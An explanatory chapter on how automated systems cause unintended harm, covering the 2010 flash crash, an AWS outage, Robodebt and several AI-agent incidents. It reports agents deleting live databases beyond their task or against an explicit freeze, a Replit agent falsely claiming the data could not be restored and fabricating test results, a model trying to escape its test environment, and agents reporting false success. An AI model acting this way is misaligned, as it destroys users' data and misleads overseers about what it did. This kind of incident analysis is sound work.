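The researchers who studied German petrol stations had to guess which stations used pricing software. But official investigators can often demand trading records, internal emails and sworn testimony, so they can trace a failure from start to finish. Two official inquiries and one company's account of its own outage contain enough detail to answer the three questions from the refund example: what each party intended, whether any step deviated from its instructions, and which single change would have prevented the result.

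### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US trading in shares and in futures, published a joint staff report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes a long summary of it.

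The fall centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. The regulators did not name the company, which was Waddell & Reed. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

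Investors were already worried about the European debt crisis. The value of the buy orders waiting for E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The rest happened in about 13 minutes:

1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300.
2. These firms rarely hold more than 3,000 to 4,000 contracts between them. From 2:41 to 2:44 they reduced their holding by about 2,000, and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the process.
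3. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.
4. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by another 1.7%, and the waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million.
5. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

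The fund's rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That works if the volume comes from new buyers, but here much of it came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Suppose each contract the program sold set off k further trades within a minute. The program would then sell 0.09 × (1 + k) more contracts in the next minute. If that figure were above 1, which requires k to be greater than about 10, the program's sales would grow without any outside push, as the booksellers' prices did. With a k of 5, each contract sold would still lead to about 0.5 more in the next minute.

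This loop made the fund sell its contracts much sooner, though it could not increase the fixed number to be sold. The program finished in about 20 minutes. For an earlier order at least as large, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically after a sudden price change, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market, leaving some shares with almost no buyers. Orders to trade at any price were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post because they have to quote something, and a few shares sold for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

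A pause therefore seems to have helped one market and hurt the other, probably because the exchange stopped everyone at once, whereas the firms stopped separately and left the remaining sellers without buyers.

The parties had ordinary aims. The fund wanted protection, the high-frequency traders wanted small holdings, and the dealers wanted to avoid trading on prices that might be wrong. The regulators reported no program that broke its rule. A minimum price or a minimum duration in the fund's program would probably have prevented a fall of this size, although the market was already weak and another large order might have had a similar effect later.

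### The dispute over the crash

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the emphasis on the fund. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the fund made less than 5% of the sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline.

These figures are compatible with the regulators' explanation. A program that sells 9% of the *previous* minute's volume will make up less than 9% of the current minute's volume whenever trading is speeding up. Net sales are also a better measure of selling pressure than total volume when traders are passing the same contracts around. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the fund's program sold about 35,000 of that. Investors who were adding to their positions bought about 50,000. If everyone else had acted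 the same way without the program, the buyers would have roughly matched the sellers.

In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identify the account behind every trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. The regulators based part of their explanation of the crash on an early version of the paper, so the paper does not independently support them.

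Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrage traders normally keep prices aligned by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* presents evidence of this breakdown, which would have left a large seller dependent on the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research adds that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash. The breakdown may explain how the fall became so deep, but this account still requires a large seller or some other source of selling pressure.

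A criminal case then raised the possibility that somebody had wanted prices to fall. Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to wire fraud and "spoofing", which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The CFTC (2016) announced the plea and a proposed settlement of its own case. On the day of the crash, according to Fortune (2016), Sarao's program placed sell orders worth about $200 million, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and changed them thousands of times before cancelling them. In 2020 a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

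Even that may be too strong. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed all the orders in the market, including those that never led to a trade. Sarao's sell orders were priced well away from the market price, and imbalances among such orders had little or no relationship with later price changes. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, though they can't rule out that some programs were monitoring these imbalances. They also argue that neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen such an effect.

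Sarao's conviction establishes that he meant to deceive other traders, but there is no evidence that he meant to cause a market crash. The crash therefore still counts as unintended, even though not everyone involved acted innocently.

Aldrich and colleagues also question the effect of the five-second pause. Reports of trades in a popular fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late at about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were out of date. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and the regulators did not think that data delays were the main cause of the crash. The label and the pause came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

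### How Amazon's software deleted an address

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing services, had a major outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. The details come from AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, so they have not had the outside scrutiny that the other two cases received.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of computers. These computers change constantly, so AWS updates the DNS record automatically. A program called the Planner produces lists of addresses, or plans, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. The copies run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

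An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. Two Enactors, here called A and B, combined these rules in a way that AWS had not anticipated:

1. A checked its plan, found that it was newer than the last one, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. B applied one of them and began its clean-up.
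3. A finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced B's plan with its own, which was by now very old. Its earlier check was out of date.
4. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was so old. That plan was now in use, so the address record became empty.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not find the database. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They had restored the record by 2:25 a.m.

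Other services took almost 12 more hours to recover. The software that manages AWS's rented computers uses DynamoDB to regularly renew a lease on each physical server. When the database came back, so many leases had expired that attempts to renew them timed out, and every failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system until it caught up.

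New machines then came into service before their network settings had arrived. They failed automatic health checks, and the checking system kept removing working equipment and putting it back. This increased the checking system's workload and caused more delays. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off part of the automatic response, which let them bring all the healthy equipment back into use.

AWS wanted an address record that was always current and a system that could survive the loss of any one part. Both Enactors followed their instructions, but those instructions did not produce what AWS wanted. AWS attributes the outage to a "latent defect", so it would be misleading to say that the system worked as designed.

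As in the refund case, the fault depended on timing, so a test without a long delay would not have found it. If A had repeated its check as part of the write, it could not have applied the old plan. If the clean-up had skipped any plan in use, the record would have contained old addresses instead of none, which would probably have been less harmful. Even with both changes, another long database failure could still have overwhelmed the renewal software. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault, and promised to limit how much equipment a failed health check can remove.

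### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they couldn't, the government demanded repayment.

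Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. While on benefits, she correctly reports that she earns nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. To disprove this, she may have to find payslips from years earlier, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

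The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people through the scheme, according to The New Daily (2023).

Officials had chosen the averaging rule behind these demands, and some of them knew about its problems before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers advised that calculating benefits from averaged income might not be consistent with the law. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that an assistant director, Tenille Collins, also objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts. Her director shared these reservations but felt pressure to move quickly. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in March 2015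 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

The scheme continued even though critics were publicly questioning its accuracy and legality by the end of 2016. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission later said this report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", as quoted in The Canberra Times. The government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

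The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. In 2026 it found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of another department while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

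In the terms of the opening section, at least some officials foresaw the risk of wrongful demands and accepted it. Anyone who knew about the legal advice could foresee unlawful demands, and anyone who knew that casual workers' incomes vary could foresee incorrect ones. Perhaps nobody wanted to charge people for debts they did not owe. The government wanted savings, and its eagerness for savings resembles the short-sightedness that Merton described.

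The software seems to have followed its instructions throughout, and those instructions caused the harm. The simplest fix would have been to treat a high average as a reason to look for more evidence, not as proof of a debt. Officials could also have prevented the harm by giving the Cabinet the legal advice, if ministers had acted on it.

### Whether such accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Systems are prone to this when they combine *interactive complexity* with *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily understand at the time. Tight coupling lets a failure spread before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of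 the system, even if they are rare.

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A pump shut down, a safety valve stuck, and an indicator in the control room misled the operators. Each fault was manageable, but the combination was hard to recognise in time. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding parts that can interact. He saw a conflict between complexity, which requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, and tight coupling, which requires fixed procedures and central control.

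In Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall apply this theory to the 2010 crash. They compare the market to a sandpile on which any extra grain might start an avalanche, so they think it is a mistake to ask whether Waddell & Reed or Sarao was the real cause. They argue that if one large order could move the market by 5%, such moves would happen far more often.

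The state of the market clearly mattered, but so did the fund's order, which was more unusual than this implies. The regulators found only two single-day selling programs of that size or larger in the previous 12 months, and the fund had executed one of them far more slowly.

Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* were more hopeful than Perrow. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, some of which had operated complex and dangerous equipment with very few serious accidents. They attributed this to backup systems, constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. They also found that authority could shift during an emergency to whoever knew most about the problem. On the carriers, even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations. If they are right, an organisation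 can combine central procedures with improvisation after all.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. He found more dangerous incidents than the good safety record suggested and largely sided with Perrow. Other critics, including the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, object that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. Without one, analysts can easily end up calling a system complex and tightly coupled only after it has failed.

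The AWS outage strongly supports part of Perrow's theory. The company ran three Enactors to make the system safer, but the accident could not have happened with only one. This counts against the view that backups simply add reliability. The engineers did much of what high-reliability researchers recommend, including improvising repairs and overriding the automatic response, but they could do so only after the damage had spread.

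Neither that outage nor the 2010 crash shows that accidents of this kind are unavoidable. In both cases, a small change to one rule would probably have prevented the accident. Perrow could reply that a different combination of rules would have failed eventually. Two accidents can't settle that question, which would require comparing accident rates between similar systems with more and less coupling. Designers can also reduce coupling. After the 2010 crash, the SEC introduced five-minute pauses for shares that had moved 10% within five minutes. Clearfield and Weatherall accept that such measures help but note that the complexity remains. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost almost $10 million a minute for 45 minutes.

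Robodebt hardly fits Perrow's theory, because its central calculation was a division by 26 and people had years to stop it. Research on high-reliability organisations explains more, because it stresses reporting problems and acting on the reports. Yet it mostly describes organisations whose members all want to avoid an accident. When officials have reasons to hide a problem, a better reporting system may not be enough.

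AI could increase complexity and coupling in systems like Amazon's. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, expects some companies to let AI agents respond to faults before any person does. He accepts that the agents will often succeed, but when they can't fix a fault, their attempts may make it worse before a person gets involved. That person will then have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents have done since. This is a prediction, but Amazon's health checks had a similar effect without AI when they removed working machines.

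### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of failures in the United States affected banking, email and air travel within about a week. Many people blamed AI. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, collected the explanations that the organisations gave:

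| Organisation | What happened | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Some customers could not use banking services | An internal software bug delayed transactions involving other banks |
| Microsoft | Users could not reach email and other services | A months-old bug, more traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The longest nationwide halt to departures since September 2001 | A flood of network traffic destabilised old equipment |
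| United Airlines | A brief delay to departing flights | A technology problem |

None of these explanations mentions AI. The evidence that outages had become more common was also mixed. Downdetector, a service that collects complaints about websites and apps, received almost 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

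David Woods, an emeritus professor at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems fail, blames the way organisations run their systems. He told Walker that organisations are pushing increasingly complex systems to work faster and more cheaply, and are cutting tests, cross-checks and other safeguards to do it. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, thinks the incidents have very little in common. She says they are cascading failures, a decades-old problem, and have nothing to do with AI-written code. She compares them to a broken traffic light that blocks one junction, then the surrounding streets, then the whole area.

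The two views are partly compatible. Fong-Jones explains how a small fault spreads, and Woods explains why there may be less to stop it. Microsoft's account fits the traffic comparison well, since its servers were overwhelmed while recovering, much as Amazon's renewal software had been a year earlier. Woods and Fong-Jones disagree about whether the outages reflect a recent change. If Woods is right, organisations that kept their tests and safeguards should have had fewer or smaller failures. Fong-Jones's view implies that the week was mostly a coincidence, and the low monthly count gives this some support.

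AI may still have contributed indirectly. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Trust, but prepare* that AI now finds security flaws faster than people can repair them, and that hurried repairs can break old systems. They cite a Washington Sun report that banking executives and National Security Agency officials had told lawmakers that such repairs contributed to some of the outages. Fong-Jones's remark about AI-written code does not rule this out, because people can break a system while fixing a flaw that AI found. But such a repair does not seem to explain the FAA's failure, which the government attributed to replacing old copper wires with fibre.

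The companies' brief statements can't settle the question. "An internal software bug" could describe an old mistake, a rushed repair or code that an AI system wrote the week before. To tell these apart, investigators would need the history of changes to each system, including who or what made each change, why, and which tests it passed.

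## Incident reports on AI agents in use

When an AI agent destroys something valuable, the people affected sometimes publish its commands and messages within a day or two. Their accounts often contain more detail than a company's statement about an outage. But they want somebody else to take the blame, and they usually publish before anyone independent has checked their accounts.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

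PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its main database. The fullest account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day. The agent worked inside Cursor, a program for writing code, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the deletion happened in four steps:

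1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It found that some login details did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway.
3. For this it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give orders to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage.
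4. The agent sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live customer data, and Railway's software deleted it without asking for confirmation. The backups seemed to disappear with it.

This took nine seconds. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

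Four parties had made decisions that contributed to the loss:

- PocketOS had left the token in a file that the agent could read, and relied on Railway for its recent backups. It had also given the agent written safety rules.
- Cursor's maker had written its own rules for the agent. Cursor's documentation also says that sensitive actions need a person's approval by default.
- Anthropic had supplied a model that could plan and run such commands, and left it to Cursor and its users to decide which tools the model could use.
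- Railway had built an interface that carried out any delete command with a valid token at once. Its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

None of these parties wanted the data deleted, and nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It is less clear whether the agent broke its instructions. The one rule on destructive actions that it later quoted prohibits destructive *git* commands, which change the stored history of a program's code. The command to delete a storage volume was not a git command, though whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted it to apply here too.

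### What would have saved the data

The most reliable single fix was to delay permanent deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a customer who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. Commands sent directly by software, like the agent's, took effect immediately. Applying the same delay to these commands would have preserved the data whatever the agent's reason for deleting it, although the rental firms would still have lost access until somebody noticed. Railway made this change within days.

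A token with narrower permissions might not have prevented the deletion. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replied that it did, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice of scope obvious. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, tried the process and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. PocketOS presumably needed its token to change web addresses in the live environment, and any token with that power could also have deleted the live data.

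Asking a person to approve the command might not have worked either. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had Cursor's approvals switched on. If they were on, the request would have shown only the volume's ID, a string of letters and digits, and someone who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as an email or a text message. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because few cloud providers ask for this and a valid token normally counts as proof that the customer intended the request.

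PocketOS could also have protected itself with a recent backup at another company. That would have required no change by Railway, Cursor or Anthropic.

### The recovery and the criticism of the founder

Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says the company keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site for every customer. The agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, which casts doubt on Crane's belief that they were stored on the deleted volume. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Much of the harm therefore came from people being unable to get the data they needed over a weekend, even though it still existed.

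Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. The Daily WTF partly agrees but also blames PocketOS for leaving a powerful token in its code, not reading the documentation on backups, and depending on one company for both its live data and its recent backups. It also suspects that the team had turned off Cursor's approvals. Information Age reports that when other critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered that the agent had found the access and the company had not given it.

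Crane's answer accurately describes how the agent got the token, but it also shows why a list of granted permissions is a poor guide to what an agent can do. In the arrangements described in the opening section, a main agent passes its permissions to its sub-agents, but here nobody passed the token to the agent. The agent's real authority included every password and token it could find and use, so PocketOS could not have worked out that authority from Cursor's settings alone. A later section covers whether any of the companies would have been liable if the data had stayed lost.

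### Why the "confession" does not explain the deletion

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record", and many headlines called it a confession.

A language model answers such a question by producing text that fits what it has been given to read, which here included the safety rules, the delete command, its disastrous result and a question from an upset user. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation of that material, whatever led to the command. The Daily WTF makes this point by joking that the right question would also get the model to confess to killing President Kennedy.

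Some claims in the reply can be checked. Crane confirmed that the rules it cites are consistent with Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own. But the reply is the only evidence for the claim to have guessed, which describes how the model arrived at an earlier action. That claim may be true, but the agent might have produced the same sentence even if it had never processed the difference between staging and live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* similarly advises caution about the details because some of them come from the chatbot's own report.

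Text an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of its reasons than text it writes afterward, because the earlier text is part of the model's input when it generates the command. In the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, replacing an agent's notes changed the prices it set. Crane published the command and the apology, but not what the agent had written just before the command. Engineers could also rerun the task many times with one detail changed, such as by adding a clear label to the live volume. If the deletions stopped, that would support the agent's explanation more strongly than an apology does.

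### The Replit deletion

An earlier case shows that agents can also be wrong about facts that are easy to check. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent told Lemkin that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" and that the database could not be restored to an earlier version. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, according to his posts in LatestLY (2025).

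The false statement could have caused more damage than the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it, the app might have stayed without its data even though a working copy was available. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly also made up test results and data.

The deletion in Lemkin's case violated the agent's instructions more clearly than the one at PocketOS, because Lemkin had explicitly prohibited changes, while the PocketOS agent had only general rules. In both cases the agent could reach live data while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the development and live databases automatically and announcing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

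Similar reports have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot* (PCWPlus, September 2026) described how the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 gigabytes of important data after asking one agent to clear up what other agents had left behind. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) described an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased a finished television season weeks before its release.

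Such deletions still happen with better models. These reports can't show whether deletions have become rarer per task, because more people now use agents.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

An agent clearly sent the command in the PocketOS and Replit cases, but Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how much AI contributed to another incident. In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud. This outage was much smaller than the database outage of October 2025.

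The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed. Employees also said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the approval from a second person that they would normally need.

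Amazon responded that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said no customers had asked about the interruption.

Both explanations could be correct. The permissions made the deletion possible and, if the four sources are right, the tool chose it. Amazon did not say in its statement what Kiro did. The disagreement is over whether an engineer with the same permissions, doing the job by hand, would have deleted the environment. Amazon is right that a person could have, but how likely that was matters more. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not give the rates.

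The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that blaming users is hard to reconcile with the safeguards Amazon added afterwards, including mandatory review by a colleague. But such review is also a sensible response to human error, so it doesn't settle whether users were to blame.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that it had not affected any customer-facing service, and in its own statement called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". One senior employee described the two outages as small but "entirely foreseeable". If so, somebody could have predicted them from the permissions alone, even though they were unintended.

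### Six agents and twenty researchers

Researchers can avoid some of the weaknesses of these accounts by recording everything and checking the agents' statements against what is on their computers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this with six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to a shared chat server, where it could talk to its owner, other people and in some cases other agents. The agents could run any command on their computers and edit their own standing instructions.

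Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, and the organisers encouraged them to find ways to make the agents fail. Many of the 11 main case studies are therefore attacks, though two others are closer to accidents.

In the first, a researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. The researcher later asked it to delete the email, but the agent had no tool for deleting messages. After some pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account. The researcher agreed, and confirmed when the agent asked again. The agent then deleted the email set-up on its own computer and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

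The agent asked for confirmation twice, but it asked the researcher, who wanted one email removed and had no authority over the account. The owner, who would suffer the damage, knew nothing about the request. Asking the owner or having a tool to delete a single message would have prevented the damage. The missing tool seems especially important, because without it the agent could only fail at a small request or do something drastic.

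The next day, the owner asked the agent to summarise its work and post about it, and the agent described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent there read the post and put the first agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The accusation was false, because the researcher had asked for the deletion.

The second case began with a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, feared an endless loop and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Shapira and colleagues then tried to produce a real loop in four ways:

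| What the researchers asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Check for changed files until nothing changes | The agent stopped after about three minutes |
| Watch a file that each check also changes | The agent started two background programs with no end condition and reported success |
| Compare notes with another agent | One agent mistook its own messages for those of a second copy, and ended the exchange after about six minutes |
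| Reply whenever the other agent posts | The exchange lasted at least nine days |

During the nine-day exchange, the agents designed a procedure for working together that nobody had requested. The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was small. The background programs are perhaps a more realistic concern, because the agent had reported success and the person had no reason to look for them. Like the booksellers' pricing rules, they were not set to stop at any point.

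Shapira and colleagues state that they wanted to show that such failures exist, and did not try to estimate how often they happen. One clear example is enough to show that a failure exists. Their study can't give a rate, because they did not document every unsuccessful attempt and the participants were looking for failures. The agents in both of these cases ran on Kimi K2.5, so they don't show how the Claude agents would have behaved.

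The set-up also limits what the study can show about agents acting alone. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely planned work of their own even when their owners told them to. A more reliable system might have taken more unintended actions or noticed more of its mistakes.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

Calculating a failure rate requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which a failure could have happened. The largest published count of failures is in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from September. Mills' sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

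The total includes incidents from real use, such as when OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and incidents from tests, including some in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave. It also includes both failed and successful attempts to get around a restriction. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. In the most serious incident OpenAI has acknowledged, hundreds of its agents worked together during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

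According to Mills' sources, Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If 30,000 incidents came from 300,000 runs, the rate would be one in ten, and if they came from 30 million, it would be one in a thousand. Neither rate would apply to ordinary customers, because the companies design many tests to provoke failures. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its closed test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it had a task it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 incidents without affecting any customers.

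Public databases count events that reach the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports and label them as incidents or hazards. The monitor leaves out events that nobody reports, and it does not record how many tasks agents complete safely.

The OECD monitor's entries can also be wrong in ways that affect a count. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, but Railway restored the data, and the 30 hours in Crane's post was how long he had waited for an answer about recovery. By then PocketOS was running again on its old backup. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) covers at least two outages in a single entry and attributes them to unauthorised changes by Kiro,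 but the Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed the changes and that the earlier disruption involved a different tool. A researcher who added up the monitor's entries would therefore be counting news stories, some of which give the wrong cause or harm.

Surveys by companies that sell security products are even less useful for this purpose. Information Age cites one by Rubrik, in which 86% of more than 1,600 technology and security managers expected AI agents to outpace their organisation's safeguards within a year. The survey measures what managers expect, and Rubrik has a commercial interest in managers being worried.

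All the public sources probably also favour sudden, obvious failures. People notice a missing database within minutes, but a wrong figure in a set of accounts, like those that models introduced in the document-editing experiments, may never be reported because nobody notices it. Frequent news coverage of deletions is therefore weak evidence that they are the most common or most damaging unintended outcome.

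Comparing agents with people would also help. Engineers deleted live systems by mistake long before AI agents could. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written before the PocketOS incident, presents the 48-hour delay as protection against such mistakes. Railway now applies the delay to every deletion, so it could publish the share that customers undo, separately for people and agents. The comparison would miss mistakes that nobody notices within 48 hours. Railway would also need a way to recognise agents, because its software could not distinguish the command that deleted PocketOS's data from one sent by an ordinary script.

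## Tests of checks, approvals and records

After the deletions described in the previous section, Railway added a delay, Replit separated live data from test data, and Amazon began to require a colleague's review. These ordinary safeguards are much older than AI agents. A deployer can also have one model check another's work and keep records to help find faults afterwards. The evidence for some of these safeguards includes measurements, while for others it consists of arguments and a few incidents.

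### Models that make the same mistakes

The earlier formula for two checkers depends on the correlation between their misses. Several studies have now measured something close to that correlation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Leaving out the questions they get right prevents two good models from looking similar just because both are usually correct. Agreement was substantially higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and it was also higher between more accurate models. A team that upgrades its checker will therefore probably get fewer errors from it, but a larger share of the remaining errors may match those of the model it checks.

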